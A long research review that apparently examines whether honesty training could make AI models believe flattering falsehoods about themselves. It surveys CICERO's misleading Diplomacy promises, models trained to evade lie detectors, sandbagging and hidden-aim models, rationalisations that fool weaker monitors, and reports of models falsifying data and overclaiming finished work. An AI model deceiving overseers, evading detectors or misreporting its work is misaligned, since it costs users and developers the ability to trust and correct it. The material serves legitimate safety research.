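| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for every claim |
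| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, for three of the five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

For the subtle errors, the probe's success doesn't prove that the model secretly disbelieved the claim. Slocum and colleagues point out that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected traces of this.

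The amount of training probably matters too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, prompt-dependent beliefs gave way under pushback more easily than beliefs trained in directly, but the researchers used only 200 to 500 documents for each prompt-dependent belief, compared with 10,000 for each directly trained one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a belief confined to one context has to be fragile.

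Sturgeon, Africa and Black used similar tests to see whether a model that plays a character comes to share the character's beliefs. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. For comparison, they tested a version with emergent misalignment. On the probe's scale in the table below, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

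| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim in a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful data that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model imitating Darwin was convincing but mostly gave up his views when pressed, so a change in what a model says can leave its beliefs nearly untouched. Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect, and the probe's score rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. These results involve different claims, so the comparison is rough, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may respond to how likely a statement is to appear rather than to whether the model believes it. Still, this is some evidence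 that training can shift something like a belief as a side effect.

### From implanted facts to self-beliefs

None of these experiments shows that rewarding flattering reports would change what a model believes about itself. Slocum and colleagues gave their model tens of thousands of documents that asserted a claim, explained it and worked out its consequences. A reward is only a number attached to an answer. It may make the model more likely to say "I check my work carefully", but it doesn't explain the claim or work out its consequences, and the model keeps seeing evidence of its own mistakes as it works.

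To test the step directly, researchers could reward a model for flattering self-reports, penalise the lies that a detector caught, and leave out of training any documents about what the model is like. They would then check whether the model's choices changed along with its words, such as whether it turned down more offers of review than a model trained on the same tasks without that reward. They would also have to check whether its work had become more reliable, since turning down review might then be reasonable. A search of recent papers found no such study.

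Reward can entrench other kinds of error. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to a problem. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed because the majority was increasingly wrong and training kept reinforcing it. Performance stabilised when the researchers removed the wrong majority answers from the training signal. However, the "self-belief" in the title refers to the model's answers to problems, not to any view of itself.

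Ordinary training may also give models a false view of their abilities. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda mention that models sometimes deny having abilities that they plainly show in other contexts, possibly because they were trained to refuse certain requests. It is unclear whether the models are aware that they have these abilities. If a model also avoided harmless tasks because it believed it couldn't do them, that would be good evidence of a false self-belief, though one that understates its abilities rather than exaggerating them.

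The closest results from reward training concern how models explain their own conduct. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that models rewarded for breaking rules they had learned often argued that the rules didn't apply, but this finding concerns their reasoning, not their beliefs. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, questioned a small coding model after training that had rewarded it for cheating. The model still recognised the tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as *preventing* cheating. It might have believed this or learned to give it as an excuse.

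## CICERO, a Diplomacy player built to state its current plans truthfully

It is usually hard to establish what a model took to be true of itself when it made a statement. CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is a simpler case, because one part of it chose the moves and another wrote the messages. The developers tried to make each message match the moves CICERO was planning at the time. Its opponents could still be misled, because CICERO often revised a plan after describing it.

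In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe on which 34 regions, called supply centres, count toward victory. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Players need help from others to make progress, because two sides with equal support usually block each other. Agreements aren't binding, so a player can promise to support a neighbour and attack them minutes later.

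### How CICERO planned and wrote

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with three main parts. A planner predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and their conversations with CICERO, and chooses the moves that should do best in response. A language model then receives CICERO's intended moves and the moves CICERO is trying to get the recipient to make, and writes a message to fit them. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there. Finally, filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken CICERO's position. The planner runs again whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, and CICERO plays the latest plan when the turn ends.

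The language model learned to write by imitating nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. To connect words with plans, the developers had to label each message with the moves it implied. They couldn't use the moves the sender went on to make, since people lie in Diplomacy and change their minds. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the paper's supplement that they trained a separate model to infer the moves from the conversation, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They identified those turns by estimating how likely an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. The labels described what a sender would do if the message were sincere, even when the sender had been lying. The language model could therefore learn from liars' messages and still connect its words to the plan it was given.

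This worked fairly well. Expert players judged 117 of 126 unfiltered messages consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 105 for a version given the board but not the plan.

CICERO also played well. It played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. The developers didn't tell these players that an AI was in their games. CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

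### A truthful message and a changed plan

One example from Bakhtin and colleagues shows how a reply can alter CICERO's plan. CICERO, playing France, is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping. It asks, "Do you want to call this fight off?", and suggests that England focus on Russia while France focuses on Italy. The developers show what happens after three different replies.

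| England's reply | What the planner concludes | What CICERO does |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw, with a probability of 85% | Withdraws its fleet and begins moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it can't trust France | England will attack, with a probability of about 90% | Attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
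| Agrees, but only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving both would make France too vulnerable | Withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast |

Suppose England gives the first reply, and CICERO answers that its fleet is going back to the North Atlantic, which is its plan at the time. Before the turn ends, Germany offers to help attack England. The planner calculates that taking Edinburgh is now worth more and orders the attack. CICERO doesn't have to tell England. Every message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent, but England has left itself exposed because it believed something false about what CICERO would do.

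When people promise to withdraw, they usually convey that they intend to withdraw and also that they will. CICERO's design tied its messages to the first claim but did little to make the second one true. In its final choice, the planner picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected final score, $\tau(a)$ is the estimated probability that a human player would make that move after the same conversation, and $\lambda$ is 0.003. The second term favours keeping agreements, because people who have agreed to withdraw often do. If a person in CICERO's position would withdraw with a probability of 0.6 and attack with a probability of 0.05, to use invented figures, the term favours withdrawing by $0.003 \times \ln 12$, or about 0.0075. An average player scores about 0.143 on this scale. CICERO would therefore break the agreement to gain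 less than one percentage point of expected score.

The language model receives only one intended set of moves for CICERO, without that comparison, because the developers wanted CICERO's messages to be consistent with its moves. The model therefore can't generate a message warning England that attacking scores almost as well as withdrawing.

CICERO's language model had worse information about later turns because Brown and colleagues saved computing time by using the planner only for the current turn. For later moves, the language model relied on another model's forecast of what people would do. That model had learned from the labels that treated messages as sincere, so it probably made CICERO sound more cooperative than the planner's later moves would be. Even messages about the current turn could be slightly out of date. In fast games, CICERO used a separate machine for each conversation,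 and a new message from Germany didn't interrupt the machine writing to England.

### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though they acknowledged that some of its messages contradicted its plans. After examining transcripts of its games, Park, Goldstein and colleagues called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023).

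Their main example is a game in which CICERO again played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of plan can't explain it because CICERO had arranged the attack before it reassured England.

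"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" is right that CICERO's conduct here can't be excused as a change of plan. The conduct was deceptive by the paper's definition, which requires only a systematic pattern of causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. It is less clear that CICERO planned the deception. The planner chose moves for the current turn and didn't work out a sequence of messages in advance. The language model could see both conversations, and it had learned from human players, who often reassure the person they are about to attack. It might have imitated that pattern without any part of the system planning to deceive.

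One of the filters may also have contributed. When the choice of message seemed to matter, CICERO generated eight candidates, estimated how the recipient would respond to each, and discarded the three that would leave CICERO worst off. The developers wanted this filter to stop CICERO from revealing its attacks, so it would tend to remove a message such as a warning to England. The conversation could then be misleading even if the language model was only trying out different ways to describe the plan.

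Park and colleagues also report that after a ten-minute outage, CICERO told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They call this a bald-faced lie, but CICERO probably did not represent where it had been. It tended to invent details about a personal life because human players often mention theirs. Its developers knew this and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such errors. If CICERO had no belief about where it had been, the statement was neither a lie nor a sincere falsehood.

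In another game, CICERO broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The planner may have made that prediction, but the language model received the chosen moves without the planner's reasons for them, so its explanation was at best a plausible guess. The explanation shows a gap in self-knowledge more clearly than the broken agreement does. The developers knew that the language model was bad at explaining its moves, and they trained one of the filters to catch poor justifications. But the filter learned to distinguish human explanations from machine-written ones, so it checked whether an explanation sounded right, not whether it matched the planner's reasons.

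In later games, CICERO appeared to break commitments less often than people did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which 69 human players competed alongside copies of CICERO, knowing that an AI was playing. A program extracted the moves players promised in their messages and compared them with the players' final orders. It found broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to CICERO.

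The human players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, however. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. By the end of a game, players could usually tell which opponents were AIs, which may have made them more suspicious.

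Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed promises that didn't name a particular move, such as an offer of an alliance. It also counted a changed plan as a broken commitment if the player hadn't announced the change. CICERO's low figure therefore suggests that it usually carried out the specific moves it promised. The figure is weak evidence about vaguer reassurances, such as the promise to defend England, and doesn't distinguish lies from changed plans.

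### False predictions of one's own conduct

In an online debate about whether people could detect deception by reading an AI's internal workings, one participant used CICERO to argue that there might be nothing to detect. The participant said that CICERO never lies about its intentions but betrays people when those intentions change, so it can deceive others by making a false prediction about its future behaviour. The participant suspected that if training removes the visible signs of deception while deception is still advantageous, such predictions are what remains. They might also be easier to learn, because a few biases in how an agent sees the world could make its messages more convincing with less effort than keeping up a lie. The participant worried that training language models both to be truthful and to protect their developers' public image could have this effect, but had no example.

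Another participant replied that CICERO had a very weak model of itself, if any. Its language model was like a press secretary who hears only the current plan, not the alternatives. A better self-model would remove the unintended deception, but intentional deception would replace it, because playing Diplomacy well requires some deception. This is a case of the general argument that agents with more self-knowledge will deceive knowingly.

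The second participant also thought that good tools could reveal what CICERO might do, because the planner must compare a betrayal with its alternatives. This is convincing for CICERO. An observer who knew that attacking England was worth almost as much as withdrawing would know not to rely on the promise, even if the current plan was to withdraw. Checking only whether the message matched the plan would not reveal this.

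Each participant was partly wrong about how CICERO worked. The first said CICERO made overly cooperative predictions about itself because such predictions had been selected for making its messages more effective. Its predictions about later turns probably were too cooperative, but the developers had chosen the method that produced them to save time. The second doubted that CICERO considered how its messages would affect other players, but the filter that discarded damaging messages did consider this for the current turn.

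Whether a better self-model would make the deception intentional also depends on what CICERO would gain from using it. If the language model had information showing that an attack was nearly as attractive as a withdrawal, it could say, "I'll probably withdraw, but I might attack if Germany joins me." That prediction would be more accurate, but it would be a worse move in Diplomacy, where concealing uncertainty helps CICERO. A system that had to keep the same partners for years might do better by admitting its uncertainty. The second participant similarly argued that an agent this bad at predicting its own betrayals would struggle to keep partners outside a board game, but accepted that only evidence could settle whether unintentional deception would persist.

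CICERO can't provide evidence that honesty training leads to self-deception, because its developers never rewarded the language model for winning or penalised it for lying. The language model learned by imitation, while reinforcement learning trained the planner's estimates in simulated games without dialogue. Filters favoured some messages over others during play, but discarding a message didn't change the model that wrote it. The developers chose to separate planning from speaking, so CICERO's misleading promises can't be attributed to honesty training. They do show that a system can mislead people about its future conduct while accurately describing its current plan.

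There is also little sign that CICERO's way of talking gave it much of an advantage. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of CICERO with different abilities to communicate. The most useful form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages did, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centres. When CICERO played against people, 10.9% of its attempts at persuasion succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other.

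To test the first participant's suspicion directly, researchers would have to train the language model under competing incentives. They could reward it for messages that helped CICERO win, penalise it for messages that contradicted the current plan, and let it learn to predict CICERO's later moves. If the model came to predict more cooperative moves but CICERO's actual moves became no more cooperative, training would have produced the false prediction that CICERO's developers built in by accident.

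## What training experiments have produced so far

Three experiments from 2025 come close to the conditions under which honesty training might favour a false self-belief. One rewarded models for lies that a detector missed, another trained dishonest models to be honest, and the third rewarded models for a choice and then gave them principles against that choice. They differ in how much they reveal about what a model believes rather than what it says.

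### Rewarding lies that a detector misses

The experiment by Cundy and Gleave matches the argument most closely, because it both rewarded deception and penalised the lies its detector caught. They used leading language models to generate roughly 65,000 examples. Each gives an AI a role and a list of facts, followed by a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the AI runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable material to children because a filter failed. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident. The deceptive answer denies it and mentions that use of the app is up 12%, a flattering self-report much like the coding agent's "Yes, all tests pass."

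The next step was to mark one answer in each pair as preferred. The choice was partly random and depended on the rewards already described: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If $R_t$ is the reward for the truthful answer and $R_d$ the reward for the deceptive one, the chance of preferring the truth is

$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

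An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time. By the same formula, a detected lie should win about 12% of the time, but the paper gives 5%.

Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these preferences, mainly the small Llama 3.1 8B. They trained some directly on the stored pairs with DPO. They trained others with GRPO, using a second model trained on the preferences to score their answers. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions contradicted the facts the models had been given. Its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

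Three factors decided whether the models became honest. The first was the detector's accuracy. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO deceived the user in the great majority of their answers. In a sample of 100 prompts, a model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies gave deceptive answers 93% of the time, compared with 8% for a model trained with a detector that caught 95%.

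Based on the rewards alone, the threshold would be much lower, at one lie in three. The models kept lying against better detectors because they learned to give deceptive answers that the detectors missed. In the payoff model, hiding a lie reduced the payoff only slightly.

The second factor was exploration. DPO allows far less of it than GRPO does, and models trained with DPO deceived the user less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, deceptive answers would win roughly 17–23% of the comparisons in the training data, depending on which figure for detected lies is right. The model trained on that data lied in 15% of its answers. It had apparently learned how often the raters preferred a lie, but little about how to evade the detector.

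The third factor was how close the model stayed to the original, which GRPO controls by penalizing drift. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a stronger penalty brought deception down toward zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty can only help if the original model is honest, and Meta had already trained Llama to be honest.

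Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a lie detector is safest under four conditions:

- The detector catches more than 90% of relevant lies.
- The training method leaves little room for exploration.
- The model stays close to a trusted, honest original.
- Developers also use a separate monitor that played no part in the training.

It is uncertain whether large developers could meet these conditions. Such detectors work better on larger models, but larger models may also learn from fewer examples of successful lies. Developers of reasoning models have also been weakening their penalties for drifting.

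The experiment measured statements, not beliefs. GPT-4o compared each answer with the facts in the prompt, so it would have counted a sincere falsehood as deceptive. Better lie detectors led to fewer false reports, which may still seem to count against the self-deception argument, under which false reports should continue as detectors improve.

But the design put almost no pressure on models to deceive themselves. The detector measured the original model's internal activity as it processed each answer, not the activity of the model being trained. If the trained model had come to believe that the app had no incidents, the detector would have scored the sentence "there have been no incidents" the same as if the model were lying. A false belief could have raised the reward only by changing the wording of the answer. So the experiment provides a good deal of evidence on whether models learn to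 say things that pass a detector, but very little on whether they would learn to believe them.

### Training dishonest models to be honest

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collected models that were already dishonest in some situation and compared ways to make them honest. They call any statement the model believes to be false a lie, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

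| Setting | What the model lies about | Why it lies |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact that it knows | Its instructions give it a role with a reason to lie, such as a campaign worker |
| Harm Pressure | The answer to a multiple-choice question | The user appears to want the answer in order to cause harm |
| Password Lock | The solution to a maths problem | Training taught it to do worse unless the prompt contains a password |
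| Secret Side Constraint | A coded instruction that it can read and follow | Training taught it to deny knowing about the instruction |
| Auditing game | Its hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored | Training taught it to conceal the aim |

The first two settings used the released version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the other three used models trained to be dishonest. Wang and colleagues ruled out methods that relied on labelled examples from these settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers.

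The best single method was fine-tuning on examples of honesty in unrelated situations. In one example, the model is told to act as a car mechanic and play down dangerous faults. In half of the examples, a user finally asks whether the model has deceptive instructions, and the model admits that it does. In the other half, the model has already misled someone, for example by telling a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal, and when the user asks whether that was honest, the model admits that it was not.

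Training on honest examples raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on computer code, ordinary instructions or web pages helped clearly less. This comparison matters because three of the models had been trained to lie, and almost any further training might have disrupted that habit.

The starting figure of 27% is partly artificial, because the researchers built the Harm Pressure setting from questions that Claude always answered dishonestly. The averages are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how honest a typical model would become. Results also varied widely between settings. Combining fine-tuning and prompting reached or approached 80% honesty in three settings, and in Password Lock it recovered 58% of the model's full performance. In the auditing game, the hardest setting,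 fine-tuning made the model honest 36% of the time and prompting only 10%.

This experiment comes closer to measuring belief than the one with lie detectors. In Harm Pressure, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that Claude answered correctly when the user showed no harmful intent. In Password Lock, they kept only problems that the model solved at least 75% of the time when given the password. Wrong answers under other conditions were therefore unlikely to come from ignorance.

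However, these filters also exclude the outcome that the self-deception argument predicts. A model that sincerely held a false belief would probably give the same wrong answer in both versions, and the researchers would have dropped the question. The gains show that honesty training can bring a model's statements back into line with knowledge it still has, but not what the same training would do to a model that has lost that knowledge.

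Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own statements were false. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen lie as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen honest statement, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.82 without honesty training and 0.88 with the best combination of fine-tuning and prompting. Even models trained to lie could often recognise their lies when asked in a separate context.

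The researchers take this as some evidence that sustained deception across many contexts does not easily arise by default. It also supports the view that training tends to change what a model says before it changes what the model believes. But these models had learned to lie from examples, and no lie detector had penalised them for any remaining disbelief. Both sides of the argument would expect this result when there is no pressure to remove that disbelief.

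The auditing game matters most here because it concerns a model's self-knowledge. Developers trained the model on documents about 52 invented flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this, partly by making up other reasons for adding chocolate. When asked about hidden objectives, the model said its main goal was to be helpful.

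After honesty training and prompting, the model sometimes confessed in detail. In one reply it listed several of its biases, including the one about chocolate, so its earlier denials were probably not sincere. But it still often denied having the aim, and Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well it understands its own goals. Some of those denials may be lies that the training didn't eliminate, while others may be false but sincere. The experiment can't distinguish between them, and this is the one setting where the difference bears directly on self-deception.

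### Rewarding a choice, then asking for the opposite

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, examined how a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, which neither of the experiments above did. In five settings, they rewarded a model for one kind of choice and then gave it a "constitution", a list of principles that called for a different one.

| What training rewarded | What the principles then called for |
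|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Considering the user's intent and avoiding harm |
| Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Recommending a larger, delayed benefit | Recommending a smaller, immediate benefit |
| Recommending a smaller, immediate benefit | Recommending a larger, delayed benefit |

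The experiments trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each setting, with ten passes through about 230 examples. The model wrote 16 responses to each example, and training favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama scored how fully the response complied. In the other settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 if it didn't. Apart from a small penalty for using the wrong format, the training put no direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

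As training went on, the models followed their principles less, and their reasoning increasingly justified the rewarded choice. One model defended writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry and so help combat racism. Another model's principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but it chose an immediate benefit, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year".

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate it from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check the ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples on the same scale. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46, though in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. This is good agreement, but all 50 examples came from one round of training in one setting. Gemini also made mistakes, such as giving the "I may not even need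 it" reasoning a score of 1. And because the scores rose as the models broke more of the principles, they may partly reflect the forbidden choice rather than the quality of the argument for it.

The prompts may have encouraged the models to rationalise. In the four settings without harmful requests, the main prompt had the model state what it thought was the right answer before going through the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one pass, so it already knew that it would have to follow the principles plausibly. This isn't very reassuring, because a person who knows they will have to defend an answer may still rationalise when defending it.

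Howe and Carroll addressed the objection better in a separate test, where they told the models to follow the principles rigorously without first asking the models for their own view. The models complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell during training and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once, on one small model, so it's unclear how far the result extends.

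Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't reflect the process that led to the answer. They point out that a model could "sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning", in which case its written reasoning would be faithful but would still mislead anyone who relied on it. This fits Mele's account of self-deception.

But the experiment measured what the models wrote, not what they believed. The models may have learned to produce excuses, and the same may be true of the models in Khursheed and colleagues' study. The training also didn't penalise lies. The result therefore can't show that honesty training causes motivated reasoning, though it suggests that rewarding a choice can be enough to produce convenient reasons for it.

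These reasons could persuade other models. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor and asked it whether each answer followed the principles. The monitor correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone but approved them after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training continued. The reasoning misled a more capable monitor in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

The monitor's verdicts had no effect on training in this experiment, so the models weren't learning to persuade it. If a developer used a weak monitor to score answers during training, persuasive rationalisations would earn a higher reward.

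### How often recent models misreport their own work

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of 2026. Developers now use system cards, documents that set out a model's abilities and safety tests, to report how newer models describe their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which researchers gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, but the search tool didn't work. At the highest level of reasoning effort, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention the broken tool in 77.8% of its final messages, compared with 1.6% for Astra.

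In another test, OpenAI counted misleading reports about coding work, including false claims to have completed or checked something. Sol produced them about four times as often as Astra. The researchers chose tasks likely to elicit dishonesty, so neither test shows how often users would encounter a false report.

A more realistic simulation reran more than 54,000 past tasks from OpenAI's own coding work and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. The less serious flags, which covered overclaiming success and many other problems, appeared in 13.62% of tasks with Astra and 19.46% with Sol.

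Apollo Research also tested both models on a simulated study of AI welfare. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. When answering some follow-up questions, however, it repeated false claims or failed to correct them. Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, doing so in up to half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort. For this reason, and because they had only three days, the evaluators didn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was.

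The improvement on the search test is encouraging because anyone can verify that the tool was missing. A model can't do well on such a test just by getting better at hiding its disbelief. But Astra differs from Sol in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty training. The results also concern facts that are easy to check, where the payoff model predicts that training will favour accurate reports. They reveal little about how accurately a model describes its own motives.

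It may also be getting harder to tell whether the remaining false reports are lies. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If Astra falsely reports completing a search, its reasoning may not show whether it knew the report was false.

The evidence on Anthropic's models is similar but less specific. According to *Section 4a*, from a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, deception-related behaviours fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 stated answers confidently when it was unsure in a surprising number of cases. Those cases look more like knowing overstatement than self-deception, because the model apparently remained unsure even though its answers concealed it.

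How a developer defines honesty affects whether its tests could reveal self-deception. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same notes, reports that the system card defines truthfulness as asserting only what one believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. A model that sincerely overrated its own work would meet that standard, although separate tests for factual errors might still expose the mistake.

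### Which parts of the argument researchers have tested

None of the three experiments rewarded flattering falsehoods, penalised detected lies and also measured what the model believed.

| Experiment | Did it reward flattering falsehoods? | Did it penalise detected lies? | Did it measure belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Yes, when the detector missed them | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Partly, by comparing a model's answers in different contexts |
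| Howe and Carroll | No, it rewarded choices | No | No |

The first part of the argument, that training can make a model deceptive when undetected lies receive more reward than the truth, has good support. The accuracy of the detector strongly affects whether this happens. There is also some evidence that reward can bias a model's reasoning toward a convenient conclusion. However, honesty training often works when a model still represents the truth internally.

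The later parts remain largely untested. None of these experiments used a detector that read the disbelief of the model being trained, so no model had much to gain by losing that disbelief. It is also unknown whether rewarding false self-reports can instil a belief, as training on invented documents can. No one has measured whether such a belief would harm a model's other work enough for training to remove it.

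The most informative next step would be to repeat Cundy and Gleave's experiment with a detector that reads the model being trained and is updated as that model changes. The model's later work could then help show whether the false reports the detector stopped flagging were lies or sincere. Sincere false reports would be the first direct evidence that honesty training had changed what a model believed about itself.

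## How a false self-belief could be detected

A lie detector looks for a difference between what a model says and what it believes, and there is none when the model believes its own false statement. To catch such a statement, a developer has to compare the coding agent's report with what happened and then work out why the two differ. The agent may have misread a log, lied, repeated a stock phrase or come to believe something convenient. To help narrow down the cause, the developer can test whether the agent's errors tend to make it look good, whether it rates its own work higher than the same work by another agent, whether honesty training made its reports less accurate, and whether it acts on what it says.

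### Whether the errors flatter the agent

An agent that misreads logs at random will mistake some failed runs for passes and some passes for failures. If nearly all its errors are in its favour, something other than carelessness is probably causing them.

Simple counts can mislead here. An agent that fails nine runs in ten has few successes to underrate, so most of its errors will flatter it even if it is only careless. It is better to compare rates:

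$$B = \frac{\text{failures called passes}}{\text{all failures}} - \frac{\text{passes called failures}}{\text{all passes}}$$

$B$ is zero when the agent is equally likely to make either error, and positive when its errors lean toward the flattering side.

A positive $B$ is weak evidence of self-deception, because ordinary overconfidence also produces it. In *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, people predicted their own test scores. Both those who had seen hints to the answers and those who hadn't predicted higher scores than they got. The researchers counted only the group with hints as self-deceived, because the hints gave them evidence against their high opinion of themselves.

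A developer looking for self-deception in agents should likewise count only the runs where the agent's own log showed the failure. In most of the failed work examined in *Built on Broken Assumptions*, the agent's last test run had passed, so its claim of success may have been a reasonable conclusion from what it had seen. Even when the log does show the failure, the tendency to claim success may be a habit of speech. If most of the work reports that a model learned from announced success, it may do the same whatever the log contains.

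### Whether the agent judges its own work more kindly

A developer can control for the difficulty of the logs by having the agent judge the same log twice, once presented as its own work and once as another agent's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) reports experiments of this kind on ten models. The models rated code patches and other actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated an action that appeared as its own earlier reply, or wrote and rated the action in a single reply.

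All ten models were more lenient toward work that appeared to be their own in at least some settings. The clearest result came from GPT-5 rating its own patches for real software problems, where the official tests showed which patches worked. In a new conversation, it gave a randomly chosen working patch a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared as its previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one go, mainly because it raised its ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones.

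The bias also affected judgements of risk. In one setting, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. A model reviewing such a patch was five times as likely to approve it when the patch appeared to be its own. In another setting, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

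These results might only show that any patch gets a higher rating when it appears in an earlier reply, whoever wrote it. Khullar and colleagues tested this by presenting one model's work to another as if the second model had produced it. The bias was much weaker and often disappeared, so the models seem to have responded to something in their own work. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

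Telling a model that it had written the patch, or that another model had, changed its average rating by only about half a point out of ten. A developer who varied only the stated author might therefore conclude that the agent was impartial. The test has to show the agent the record in the conversation where it did the work, and then again in a fresh one.

The experiments didn't vary honesty training, so they don't show that it causes the bias. They also used short tasks, and the bias may be larger or smaller in long ones. The test can't detect a false belief that the agent applies to everyone. For example, an agent that thinks skipped tests never matter will excuse them in both its own work and other agents' work.

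### An invented example

Suppose a developer has records of 400 runs by the coding agent, 200 that failed and 200 that passed. The agent judges each run as its own work, and later judges the same records in new conversations that attribute them to another agent. The numbers here are invented.

| | As its own work | As another agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Failures called passes, out of 200 | 60 | 20 |
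| Passes called failures, out of 200 | 6 | 16 |
| All errors, out of 400 | 66 | 36 |
| Runs called passes, out of 400 | 254 | 204 |
| $B$ | 0.27 | 0.02 |

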